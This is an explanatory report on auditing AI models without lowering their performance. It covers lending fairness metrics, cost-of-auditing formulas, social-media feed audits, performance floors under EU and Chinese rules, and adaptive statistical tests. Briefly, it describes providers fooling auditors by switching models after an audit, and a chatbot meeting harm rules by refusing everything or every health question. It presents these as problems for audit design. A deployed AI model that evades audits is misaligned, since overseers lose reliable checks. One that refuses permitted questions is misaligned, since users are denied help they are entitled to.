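# Auditing AI models without degrading their performance

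## What an audit verifies and what it can cost the audited system

An audit of an AI model is an independent check that the model has a stated property. The property may be one the model's owner claims, such as 90% accuracy, or one the law requires, such as equal treatment of men and women. Regulators, auditing firms, journalists and researchers carry out these checks. An audit may also leave the model less accurate or slower than it could have been, or harder to improve.

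A lender might use a model to screen applications for personal loans. The model uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment history to predict whether they will repay, then approves or rejects the application. The lender is the developer, the organisation that builds or runs the audited system. The applicants are its users, although most of them never interact with the model and are only affected by its decisions. In *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, a doctoral thesis on auditing deceptive model providers, Godinot counts such people as passive users and sets out what each party wants. Users benefit when predictions are right. The developer earns more when the model's predictions appear more accurate. The auditor acts for the users, who mostly lack the money and knowledge to run a full audit themselves.

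Upstart is an American company whose machine-learning model approves and prices consumer loans for several banks. In December 2020, it agreed with two advocacy groups that the law firm Relman Colfax would examine the model as an independent monitor. The work lasted more than three years. When it ended, the firm and Upstart still disagreed about how much loss of accuracy is acceptable in a less discriminatory model, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024).

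### What an auditor can verify

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) uses "verification" to mean the ability to check claims about an AI system's development, behaviour, capabilities and safety. For the loan model, an auditor might check a property of its outputs, its performance, a fact about its training, or which model the lender actually runs.

A common output property is the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions. An auditor could measure it by sending the model 1,000 applications and counting the approvals in each group.

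| Group | Applications | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 390 | 65% |
| B | 400 | 208 | 52% |

The gap is 65 − 52 = 13 percentage points. In the notation that Godinot uses, with h for the model, X for an application, G for the applicant's group and 1 for an approval, it is

$$P(h(X)=1 \mid G=A) - P(h(X)=1 \mid G=B)$$

The formula refers to everyone who might apply, so the 13 points are an estimate from a sample.

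American lending auditors often prefer a ratio. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of the firm's four reports, divides the approval rate of the protected group by that of the comparison group and treats a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to matter in practice. In the table, the ratio is 52/65, or 0.80. The ratio and the gap can lead to different conclusions, because a five-point gap gives a ratio of about 0.95 when the approval rates are 95% and 90%, but 0.5 when they are 10% and 5%.

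Neither number proves discrimination, because a low approval rate may simply reflect a difference in creditworthiness. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) instead tests an American online lender by profit, since a lender who prices risk correctly should earn about the same return from every group. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, which suggests that Black borrowers got relatively cheap credit for their actual risk. An auditor who looked only at approval rates would not have found this. However, the profit test covers only people who received a loan. Relman Colfax left creditworthiness out of its first comparison because even a legitimate criterion may have a substitute that does less harm to the protected group. The firm used the ratio to decide when to look for such a substitute,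 not to conclude that there was discrimination.

A claim about performance should specify a task and a population as well as a number. "The model is 90% accurate" might mean that the model correctly predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan for nine in ten of last year's applicants. Even this claim is hard to check, because the lender sees repayments only on the loans it made and has to estimate what the rejected applicants would have done.

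Facts about training are harder to verify from outside. The lender may claim that it never gave the model the applicants' race, or that it trained on a particular set of records. An auditor cannot tell from approval rates whether either claim is true, since a model can produce a racial gap without being given race. As Godinot notes, privacy is also a property of the training procedure, so an auditor needs access to the training process to verify it.

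An auditor also needs to know whether the model it examined is the one in use, because even a correct measurement of the 13-point gap does little for applicants if a different model decides their cases. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes a platform that answers the auditor with a fair model and afterwards switches to a more accurate one that may be unfair. If the new model gives the same answers as the old one on every input the auditor sent, resending those inputs will not expose the switch. A provider may also advertise a full-size model but quietly serve a compressed version to save money.

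### Four costs to the audited system

An audit can make the system's outputs worse. If the rule caps the gap at ten points, the lender with a 13-point gap has to change its model, and the new model may predict repayment less well. If it does, the lender will reject more applicants who would have repaid or approve more who won't.

The audit also takes time, computation and money, which together make up its overhead. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) describes a 14-week audit of AI governance at the drug company AstraZeneca. The company put in around 2,000 person-hours, even though the auditors ran no technical tests on individual models. The study also cites a 2021 European Commission estimate that certifying one system under the EU's AI Act would cost €16,800 to €23,000 on average, or roughly 10–14% of its development cost.

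An audit may limit a developer's freedom to change its model. Upstart updated its model before the monitor, Relman Colfax, had finished analysing the previous version, which left the firm with a promising alternative to a model that no longer existed. The firm therefore asked Upstart to apply the testing method to every later update, which solves the auditor's problem but adds a step to each release.

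Finally, an audit can expose a developer's secrets. An outsider who asks a model enough questions can reconstruct it from its answers, and detailed outputs such as confidence scores make this easier. Developers respond by withholding information. The lender that Coots and colleagues studied gave them its full set of risk variables but not its own risk score, so they trained a substitute model on the same variables and examined that. They acknowledge that this weakens their explanation of why the profits differed. The profit figures themselves did not depend on the score.

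Of these costs, only worse outputs always count as degraded performance. Overhead counts when users notice it, for example when an applicant waits a minute for a decision that used to take a second, or when the lender offsets the overhead by running a smaller model. Two thousand hours of staff time are an expense but don't affect the model's predictions. Restrictions on updates degrade performance only later, as the economy moves away from the training data and the lender cannot readily retrain the model. Exposure of secrets hurts the developer's business but not the predictions, although Godinot observes that defences against model theft are hard to build without making the model less useful.

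### A formula for the cost of auditing

Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, put a number on the loss. They wrote their definition for an audit of social-media feeds, but it carries over to other systems:

$$\text{cost of auditing} = \max_{W} R(W, x) \;-\; \max_{W \text{ passes}} R(W, x)$$

Here x is the input, W is an output the system could produce, and R is the developer's reward for that output. The first term is the highest reward possible without an audit, and the second is the highest among outputs that pass the audit. The reward can be revenue, user engagement, quality or some mixture, and the cost depends heavily on which is used.

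A single application has no demographic parity gap, so it makes sense to compare whole loan models over a population of applicants. Suppose the lender has three candidate models and its reward is accuracy. The figures for this example are invented.

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90% | 13 points |
| Birch | 88% | 8 points |
| Cedar | 85% | 3 points |

Without an audit, the lender picks Ash. If the audit passes any model with a gap of at most 10 points, Birch is the most accurate model that passes, and the lender loses 90 − 88 = 2 points of accuracy. With a limit of 5 points, only Cedar passes, and the loss rises to 5 points of accuracy. With a limit of 15 points, Ash passes and the lender loses no accuracy.

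A binding limit can also leave performance intact. Suppose the lender's engineers find a fourth model with 90% accuracy and a gap of nine points. The ten-point limit still forces the lender to give up Ash, but the lender loses no accuracy by switching to the fourth model. Cen and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, passing their own audit doesn't reduce performance at all. Roughly, the conditions are that the developer can alter some features of the output without affecting its reward, and that altering those features is enough to pass. Whether a real lender can comply without losing performance is an empirical question. Relman Colfax found in its own practice that less discriminatory models often score somewhat worse, because developers compare them with the existing model on the same metric they tuned that model for.

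The formula starts from the best achievable model, which may not be the one in use. In the simulated lending market of *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), every model lost money under the default economic assumptions. A model that ignored group membership lost $154,000, compared with $180,000 for the baseline, and had smaller fairness gaps. A lender that switched from the baseline to that model under pressure from an auditor would have gained from the audit. But the baseline was not the best achievable model, so this gain does not measure how much a developer who has already searched well would lose by meeting the requirement.

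### Being checked and obeying the rule

The name "cost of auditing" is slightly misleading, because most of what the formula measures in the loan example comes from the rule, not the audit. The two-point difference in accuracy between Ash and Birch results from keeping the gap under ten points. A lender that followed the same rule without being audited would lose the same two points.

Checking has a price of its own, and an imperfect test can push it into the formula. Suppose the auditor sends 3,000 applications, split between the groups as before. The estimate of the gap then has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. A cautious auditor passes a model only if the measured gap plus this margin stays under ten. Birch, whose true gap is eight, obeys the rule and will usually fail the test. Cedar will nearly always pass. A lender that wants to be safe therefore deploys Cedar and loses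 five points of accuracy, of which two are due to the rule and three to the imprecision of the check. With 50,000 applications the margin falls below one point, Birch passes almost every time, and the three points come back. (A lenient test errs in the other direction. If it lets Ash through, the lender loses nothing and the rule has no effect.)

An audit that only sends queries and reads the answers can therefore work with almost no effect on the audited system, provided the auditor sends enough queries. The model processes some extra applications but does not change. Coots and colleagues needed no queries and left the lender's model untouched, because they worked from the records of 79,251 loans made in 2019. They traced the profit differences at least partly to a risk model that did not use race or gender. They showed that including both would correct the errors, but American lending law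 forbids lenders to do that.

The cost of complying also depends on which rule the auditor checks. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* found in simulations that demographic parity generally cost more than equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who would repay. An auditor who already has the repayment data can check either rule with similar effort.

Upstart adopted nearly all of its monitor's recommendations on how to test, but it disagreed with the standard for replacing a model. The monitor, Relman Colfax, wanted Upstart to accept a less discriminatory alternative if its estimated performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the existing model's performance. Upstart wanted to measure the difference in accuracy between the two models directly, arguing that its lenders and investors are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor replied that a difference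 can be statistically real and still too small to matter commercially. It also warned that lenders will rarely if ever adopt an alternative if it must exactly match the original on the chosen metric. More testing would not have settled this, because the two sides disagreed about how large a loss in performance the law requires a lender to accept.

Regulators can also change a rule without changing what an auditor measures. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that in April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed liability for disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. The change took effect on 21 July. It does not affect state law or the Fair Housing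 Act, according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, so it matters most for credit not secured by a home, such as personal loans. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued on 29 October to challenge the change. Whatever the court decides, an auditor can still compute the loan model's 13-point gap from the same thousand applications, but the law in force determines how much accuracy the lender must give up because of that gap.

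## Writing a requirement that can be met with little loss of performance

Two rules with the same aim can reduce performance by very different amounts. A regulator who worries that social-media companies steer their users could order every platform to show posts in chronological order, which would end personalisation. The regulator could instead allow any ranking that leaves users with roughly the same information as the chronological feed would. Because the second rule permits the chronological feed and many others, a platform can always do at least as well under it as under the first.

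Two papers work out a rule of the second kind in detail. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, proposed an audit that compares two feeds from the same platform, such as the medical advice it shows to left-leaning and right-leaning users. In 2023, Cen and colleagues adapted it to compare a user's feed with a baseline, the feed the user would see without filtering. Both papers claim that, under some conditions, a platform can pass without losing performance. The argument holds for the first audit, given its assumptions, but only a weaker version holds for the second.

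### What the audit compares

On Twitter, now X, the baseline could be the chronological timeline. As a default, Cen and colleagues suggest a random draw from the friends, accounts and pages the user has chosen to follow. The filtered feed may also contain advertisements and suggested posts. The baseline differs from user to user partly because US law makes it hard to enforce one standard of acceptable content for everybody. Free speech is protected, and Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

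The audit tests for a property called decision robustness. A feed has this property if nobody could confidently tell, from the decisions a user makes afterwards, whether the user saw that feed or the baseline. The decisions can be about anything, such as what to eat for dinner or whom to vote for in a presidential election, and the auditor doesn't need to observe them. A feed can influence a user only through its posts, so if the best statistical test cannot distinguish the two feeds, nobody could distinguish them from the user's decisions either. Cen and Shah say this standard protects the "most gullible user", a hypothetical person whose beliefs follow the feed as closely as possible.

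### How the auditor reaches a verdict

The 2023 audit has four steps:

1. The auditor picks a set of users, who may be invented, and has the platform generate a filtered feed and a baseline feed for each. Black-box access is enough.
2. The auditor shuffles the two feeds so as not to know which is which.
3. The auditor fits a statistical model to each feed. If every post has a single score, such as its political leaning, the model might consist of the mean and the variance of the scores.
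4. The auditor computes a distance between the two fitted models. The platform fails if the distance is above a threshold for any user.

In symbols, the platform fails if

$$\Delta^\top I\,\Delta \;>\; \frac{2q}{m}$$

On the left, Δ lists the differences between the fitted parameters of the two feeds, and I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely each post pins down those parameters. On the right, m is the number of posts in each feed and q is a chi-squared quantile, a number from a standard statistical table. It depends on the number of parameters and on the false-alarm rate, which is the chance of failing a platform whose two feeds come from the same source. A lower false-alarm rate gives a larger q. The auditor computes the distance twice, taking I from each feed in turn, and the platform fails if either result is too large. (This makes the shuffle unnecessary, because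 swapping the feeds gives the same two distances.)

If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, the distance becomes

$$\frac{(\mu' - \mu'')^2}{v} + \frac{(v' - v'')^2}{2v^2}$$

where the v in the denominators comes from the feed that supplies the Fisher information. A difference in means counts for less when the posts are widely spread, because it is then harder to notice.

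Cen and colleagues use 30 posts, a false-alarm rate of 1% and two parameters. The quantile is 9.21, so the threshold is 2/30 × 9.21, or about 0.61. If both feeds have a variance of 1, the distance is the squared difference in means, and the means may differ by up to √0.61, or about 0.78.

That limit applies to the measured means, which vary by chance. The measured difference between two 30-post feeds has a standard error of about 0.26, so a platform with a true difference of 0.78 would fail at least half the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to keep the true difference to about 0.36 or less. Cen and colleagues point out that the platform can run the test itself beforehand. It would then need no safety margin, but only if it knows which users and baseline feeds the auditor will use.

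### How the numbers in the rule change its cost

How much revenue auditing costs a platform depends on the numbers in the rule. Suppose a platform earns 100 + 40d − 20d², where d is the difference in means between the filtered feed and the baseline. It earns 100 if it shows the baseline, and its revenue peaks at 120 when d is 1. The numbers are invented, but the shape of the curve comes from Cen and colleagues, who assume that revenue first rises and then falls as a feed moves away from what the user follows. Both feeds have a variance of 1, and the limits ignore the chance variation described above.

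| Posts per feed | False-alarm rate | Threshold | Largest difference in means | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01% | 1.23 | 1.11 | 0 |
| 30 | 1% | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 5% | 0.40 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.06 | 0.25 | 11.3 |

A rule that required using the baseline feed itself would reduce performance by 20. All four versions in the table require the filtered feed to be "similar" to the baseline, but the reductions they cause range from zero to more than 10.

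An auditor who tests more users must make the test for each one more lenient to keep the same overall false-alarm rate. For example, an overall rate of 1% across 100 users requires a rate of about 0.01% for each user, which is the first row.

The length of the feed has the largest effect in the table. More posts give the auditor more evidence, so smaller differences become detectable. The rule therefore sets no fixed limit on steering. A feed with a measured difference of 0.5 passes every day at 30 posts a day, but the same difference would fail over a month, when the user sees 900 posts and the limit is 0.14.

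A regulator could avoid this by writing the permitted difference into the rule and choosing the sample size only to control errors. Huleihel and Refael (2024) design their test this way in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*. The test passes a platform whose influence is below one stated level and fails a platform whose influence is above a second, higher level. They calculate how many feeds the auditor needs to tell the two cases apart.

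### When compliance costs nothing

Cen and Shah prove that a platform can meet the requirement with no loss of performance if it can change some features of its feeds without affecting its reward, and changing those features can make the feeds as hard to tell apart as necessary. The platform also needs a large enough supply of varied posts, and the feeds must be finite in length.

Suppose that a platform earns most by showing two groups of users feeds whose means are 2 apart, each with a variance of 1. The distance is 4, far above the threshold of 0.61. Suppose also that revenue depends only on the means. The platform can then add posts from further out on both sides until each feed has a variance of 6.6. The means are still 2 apart, but the distance falls to 4/6.6, or 0.606, just below the exact threshold of 0.614. The platform passes and earns as much as before. Left-leaning users now see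 some right-leaning posts and vice versa, so Cen and Shah argue that the audit encourages diverse content even though the rule never asks for it. (Their theorem as printed requires at least two features that don't affect reward, which would exclude their own example with one. The argument works with one.)

### Why the proof fails for a fixed baseline

Cen and colleagues give almost the same proof for the 2023 audit. The proof starts from two feeds that the platform has chosen to maximise its reward and adds variety to both. In the 2023 audit, however, one of the feeds is the baseline, which the platform cannot change.

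Suppose that the baseline has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the platform earns the most when its filtered feed has a mean of 2. If the auditor takes the Fisher information from the baseline, the distance is 2² plus half the squared difference in variance. Raising the variance of the filtered feed to 6.6 leaves the first term at 4 and makes the second 15.7. The platform fails if either distance is too large, so a mean of 2 is unacceptable however varied the feed is. The platform has to bring the mean within 0.78 of the baseline's and earn less.

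A weaker result carries over, which is that the platform loses no revenue whenever at least one of its most profitable feeds is close enough to the baseline to pass. Features that don't affect revenue still help, but the platform should now match them to the baseline. For example, a feed with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 3 has a distance of 2.25 and fails. If the platform cuts the variance to 1, the distance drops to 0.25 and the feed passes with no loss of revenue, so the audit gives the platform a reason to reduce variety here.

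The simulation in the 2023 paper seems to support the opposite conclusion. It models one user and describes each post by a single number, such as an estimate of the day's temperature. The baseline has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Cen and colleagues simulated the audit 1,000 times for each combination of mean and variance in the filtered feed. Feeds failed more often as they moved away from the baseline. But at a mean of 0.5, a slightly higher variance made the feed more likely to pass, which Cen and colleagues take as a reason for platforms to diversify.

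This gain must come from chance variation, because at the true values extra variance only increases the larger of the two distances. The variance measured from 30 posts is often off by a quarter, and a feed that happens to look too uniform gets a larger distance, so it helps to aim for slightly too much variance. The benefit would fade with longer feeds, and Cen and colleagues say it holds only for variances not too far from 1. The simulation used no real posts, users or revenue and did not estimate the loss from compliance. The NeurIPS 2021 version of Cen and Shah's paper contains no experiments.

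### Assumptions about posts and revenue

Both papers treat the posts in a feed as independent draws from one distribution, but real ranking systems choose posts partly in response to what the user has just clicked. Huleihel and Refael also object that a one-off test lets a platform comply while the auditor is watching and stop afterwards. In their model, each post depends on the one before it, and the auditor follows the feeds over time.

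Huleihel and Refael also disagree with the "most gullible user" standard. Such a user may be unrealistically easy to influence, which would lead to frequent false alarms, and a rule built around that user would prevent anyone from changing their opinions gradually. They instead average the platform's influence over many users. This should make compliance easier, but an average can hide strong steering of a small group. Cen and Shah test each pair of feeds separately to avoid that problem.

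The assumption about revenue is harder to defend. The proof that compliance costs nothing requires some feature that doesn't affect revenue, and variety probably does affect it. Cen and colleagues assume that posts too far from what a user follows are irrelevant to that user and bring in less money. If so, a feed with the right average but widely scattered posts will contain many that the user skips. The platform may know how large this effect is, but a regulator usually doesn't.

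The rule may leave unconstrained a feature that the public cares about. Suppose that most posts in the baseline are politically moderate, and that the posts' political scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A platform could replace them with a feed in which half the posts score −1 and half score +1. The new feed has the same mean and variance, so an auditor who measures only those two numbers finds a distance of zero, although every moderate post has disappeared. Cen and Shah acknowledge that a badly chosen description of the content could make the rule ineffective, and advise auditors to try several statistical models.

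### Evidence from real platforms

No published study appears to have run this audit on a live platform or measured what a platform loses by passing it. There is some evidence on separate parts of the argument.

Auditors can collect paired feeds from real services. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) had automated accounts each browse two feeds, then measured which content one feed amplified more than the other. This comparison works only if browsing one feed doesn't change the other. If it did, the feeds should have grown steadily more alike, but the amplification estimates levelled off as the accounts built up a history.

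The choice of baseline needs more care than the theory suggests. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) compared the algorithmic and chronological timelines of 243 X users in late 2023. The algorithmic timeline contained less news, but the news was less extreme and slightly more reliable. A rule that kept X close to the chronological timeline could therefore have made its users' news more extreme and slightly less reliable. Cen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, since the baseline of someone who follows conspiracy theorists will be full of conspiracy theories.

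The best evidence on performance loss comes from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomised trials with about 200,000 users in total. In the first, Nextdoor filtered comments in response to reports, which reduced views of offensive comments by 12% and had no detectable effect on anything else users did. The second tested a stronger filter, which hid posts and comments from the newsfeed if they scored above a set level for offensiveness. This filter also changed what users saw but not how they behaved. The results suggest that a narrow restriction can leave engagement intact, but the trials filtered only one kind of content, and a rule about the whole feed could affect users far more.

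### Drafting the requirement

A regulator who wants to limit the loss of performance should specify the outcome that matters and let the developer decide how to achieve it. A limit on a lender's approval gap lets its engineers use any model that meets it. A ban on certain variables rules out every model that uses them, even one that would price loans more accurately. For the lender that Coots and colleagues studied, a model that included race and gender would have done so. Legislators may have good reasons for such a ban, but any loss of accuracy is one of its drawbacks.

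The outcome measure also has to cover the harm the regulator wants to prevent. If the regulator wants users to keep seeing moderate posts, the rule should count moderate posts, not just measure the average leaning of the feed.

Before adopting a rule, the regulator can estimate how much it would reduce performance. For each proposed wording, someone searches past data for the best-performing system that would pass and compares it with the best system overall. The wording should include the threshold, sample size and false-alarm rate, because these can affect performance as much as the rule itself. The search should also allow for the safety margin a developer needs against an unlucky test result. An independent team should repeat at least part of the search, since a developer who opposes the rule has little reason to look hard for a good system that complies.

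Past data cannot show how users would react to a feed they have never seen. To find out, the platform can give a random group of users a compliant feed and compare their activity and the revenue they generate with everyone else's. Nextdoor's second trial tested its filter this way, with 50,000 users in each group, but it measured behaviour and not the performance lost by passing an audit.

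## Setting a minimum-performance condition and testing it

A developer can easily comply with a rule that only limits harm by making the system useless. A lender that rejects every applicant has a demographic parity gap of zero, and a chatbot that refuses every question never gives a dangerous answer. An auditor can prevent this with a minimum-performance condition, or floor, which requires the system to achieve at least a stated score on a stated task and population.

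A floor also protects users from systems that are simply bad. A model that wrongly rejects a third of the creditworthy applicants in every group treats the groups alike and still harms people. If the auditor applies the floor to each group separately, it also protects small groups whose poor results barely change the average. (Auditors have another use for floors, since a developer who alters answers to pass a fairness test usually makes them less accurate.)

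Setting a minimum for overall accuracy rarely lowers a model's performance, because the model the developer would choose anyway usually meets it. Requiring a minimum in every group is more demanding, because the developer may have to accept a lower average to bring one weak group up to the required level.

### Choosing the task, population, metric and level

For the loan model, the task might be to predict whether an applicant will repay a two-year personal loan. The population could be everyone who applies or only the people who receive a loan. A test on borrowers is easier, but it leaves out rejected applicants, who have the most to lose from the model's errors.

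Accuracy alone is a poor metric here. If 80% of applicants would repay, a model that approves everybody is 80% accurate and has no demographic parity gap, so it would pass an 80% floor even though it ignores the applications. The auditor can set the floor well above 80%, or replace accuracy with separate minimums for the share of applicants who would repay that the model approves and the share who would not repay that it rejects. A model that approves everybody would fail the second minimum because it rejects nobody.

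Makers of fingerprint and face recognition systems already work with paired error rates. *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, covers both false acceptance (letting a stranger in) and false rejection (locking the owner out). If only false acceptance were limited, a scanner that rejected everybody would pass.

The minimum level can be based on what the technology achieves or what users need. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, a draft revision of the US government's identity guidelines cut the permitted false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, partly because the technology had improved. A level based on the best systems keeps rising and may eventually exclude systems that still serve people well. For the loan model, a regulator could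 instead use the accuracy of the human loan officers the model replaces, so that the level wouldn't rise as models improve.

### Average or every subgroup

An audit of average performance gives almost no information about a small group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives the example of a system that fails 15% of the time, three times the permitted rate, for a group that makes up 1% of the population. It fails 2% of the time for everyone else, so the overall failure rate is only about 2.1%. An audit of 400 random cases certifies this system with a probability of 0.849, and an audit of 1,600 certifies it almost every time, because the extra cases make the auditor more confident about the average without protecting the small group.

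The audit of 400 cases contains about four from the failing group. To have an 80% chance of certifying an acceptable group of that size, the auditor would need 31,200 random cases, of which about 312 would come from the group. An auditor who knows which group to examine can draw those 312 cases directly and skip the rest, but this doesn't help with a failing group that nobody has thought of.

Existing standards often leave the choice open. The FIDO requirements, for example, include an optional evaluation of how performance differs across demographic groups.

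### The accuracy duty in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a minimum level of performance from high-risk AI systems but does not set a numerical threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The developer must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article also asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

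In practice, an auditor can check the system against the developer's own declaration. This lets developers choose a metric that fits their product, but it also encourages them to declare a modest level of performance. The auditor still has to decide whether that level is "appropriate", and the article contains no method for doing so and no rule on whether the level applies on average or in every group. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify legal shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

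Technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail, but they are late. The EU gave this delay as one reason for postponing the duty in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from a think tank on data protection, puts its publication on 24 July 2026 and its entry into force three days later. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 15 now applies from these dates:

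| Type of high-risk system | Start date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market on the relevant date is generally exempt from the duty unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private lender could therefore avoid the accuracy duty for years by keeping an old model unchanged, even if a new one would predict repayment better.

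### Numerical floors for chatbots in China

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets numerical requirements for generative AI services offered to the public. This national standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025, lists 31 types of risky content, from discrimination and privacy violations to political offences such as inciting subversion of state power. Its minimum requirement for acceptable content is therefore partly a censorship rule, but the way it combines conditions is useful for other purposes.

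| Condition | Required level | A chatbot that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs free of the listed risks | At least 90% | Passes |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | At least 95% | Passes |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | At most 5% | Fails |

The 90% level is in the main text of the standard. The two refusal rates come from an appendix of reference methods, though the main text requires services to answer every question that isn't obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain illegal content. Assessors who follow the appendix draw at least 1,000 questions for the content test and at least 300 for each refusal test. It is unclear how far China will enforce the stricter parts, and the translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that it will enforce them fully because competition among Chinese AI companies is so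 fierce.

All three rates are averages, so a chatbot can pass even if it does badly on one topic. The bank of questions that a chatbot should answer must contain at least 500 questions, with at least 20 on each of several topics, including health, age and gender. Suppose 20 of 500 questions are about health, and a chatbot refuses all 20 but answers the rest. Its refusal rate is 4%, so it will usually pass, even though it is useless to anyone with a question about health.

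### Testing every subgroup at once

Auditors who want to enforce a floor in every group often have only 10 to 50 cases to work with, because expert judgements of a system's answers are expensive. Testers look where they expect trouble, follow up whatever they find and stop when they have seen enough. Ordinary significance tests are not valid when testers work this way. If a tester checks the p-value after every case and stops as soon as it looks significant, even a sound system will eventually fail.

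Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, designed a test that permits this way of working. It sets two claims against each other. The developer's claim is that every sufficiently large group scores at least q on average:

$$V(S) \ge q \quad \text{for every group } S \text{ with } \mu(S) \ge \varepsilon$$

Here V(S) is the system's average score in group S, μ(S) is the group's share of the population, and ε is the smallest share that counts. The auditor makes the opposing claim that, after some case number τ no larger than its budget of m cases, every group it picks will be a failing one, with an average score below q.

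The audit then runs as follows:

1. The auditor picks a group that makes up at least ε of the population, using everything learned so far.
2. The auditor draws a random case from that group and marks the system's answer as right or wrong.
3. The auditor updates the evidence against the developer's claim. If it reaches 20, the system fails.
4. From case m onwards, the auditor also updates the evidence against its own claim. If that reaches 20, the system passes.
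5. If neither number has reached 20, the auditor returns to step 1 or stops without a verdict.

The auditor can switch groups or stop at any time, but it can't pick a group after seeing the answer or handpick the worst cases within a group.

### How the evidence adds up

Each running total of evidence is an e-process that starts at 1. If the claim under test is true, the total's expected value is at most 1 whenever the auditor decides to stop, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however often the auditor checks it. Zhou and colleagues explain this as a bet in which the auditor stakes money against the developer's claim. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes a profit on average.

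The simplest version compares the floor with a specific lower accuracy. Suppose that the floor is 0.8 and the auditor bets on 0.6. After each case, the auditor multiplies the evidence by the probability of that result at an accuracy of 0.6, divided by its probability at 0.8:

$$\text{right: } \frac{0.6}{0.8} = 0.75 \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{0.4}{0.2} = 2$$

Every wrong answer doubles the evidence, and every right answer reduces it by a quarter. After eight wrong and eight right answers, the evidence is 2⁸ × 0.75⁸, or about 25.6, and the system fails. Seven of each give only 17.1, which is too little for it to fail. Five wrong answers in a row would also fail it, since 2⁵ is 32.

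In a group exactly at the floor, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. In a group with 90% accuracy, the average multiplier is 0.875. The average is at most 1 in every group that meets the floor, so the auditor can move between groups without invalidating the guarantee.

How quickly the test catches a failing group depends on how badly the group fails. The figures below are approximate and assume that the auditor stays in one group.

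| True accuracy in the group | Cases needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15 |
| 60% | 29 |
| 65% | 54 |
| 70% | 456 |
| 75% | The evidence tends to shrink |

A group at 75% violates the floor, but an auditor who bets on 60% will rarely detect the violation. Zhou and colleagues therefore also let the auditor adjust that bet after each case to match the failure rate so far.

Early losses can also slow the test. If the auditor begins in a group where the system performs well and sees 18 right and 2 wrong answers, the evidence drops to about 0.02 and would have to rise almost 900-fold for the system to fail. To reduce this problem, Zhou and colleagues divide the stake among bets that begin at different cases, so that later bets do not carry the earlier losses.

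### What it takes to pass

Evidence for a pass works the same way, except that right answers count in the developer's favour. If the floor is 0.8 and the bet is on 0.9, a right answer multiplies the evidence by 1.125 and a wrong one halves it. Even a perfect system needs 26 right answers for the evidence to reach 20. With a budget of 40, the count starts at case 40, so the system can pass at case 65 at the earliest.

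The auditor has to wait until the budget is used up because a search that has found nothing so far may still succeed. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before that point, no valid test can have a detection rate higher than its false-alarm rate. They suggest a larger budget where failures are dangerous or rare. The auditor could also set the budget to the number of cases a typical user would try. Budgets of 10, 40 and 70 gave similar results in their experiments.

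It matters a great deal to the developer whether a system may operate unless it fails the audit or only if it passes. A system exactly at the floor in every group fails at most 5% of the time and passes at most 5% of the time, so most audits of it would end without a verdict. The developer therefore needs little safety margin under the first rule, but the second would keep this system off the market. Even 85% accuracy in the groups the auditor picks isn't enough to pass with a bet on 0.9, because the evidence for a pass tends to shrink slightly.

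### How the test performed

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on three datasets with an automated auditor that used earlier answers to learn where the system was likely to be weak. A failing group had to make up at least 5% of the population.

| | Science questions | Clinical notes | Bird images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 448 | 2,268 | 11,788 |
| Right and wrong answers | Simulated | Real | Simulated |
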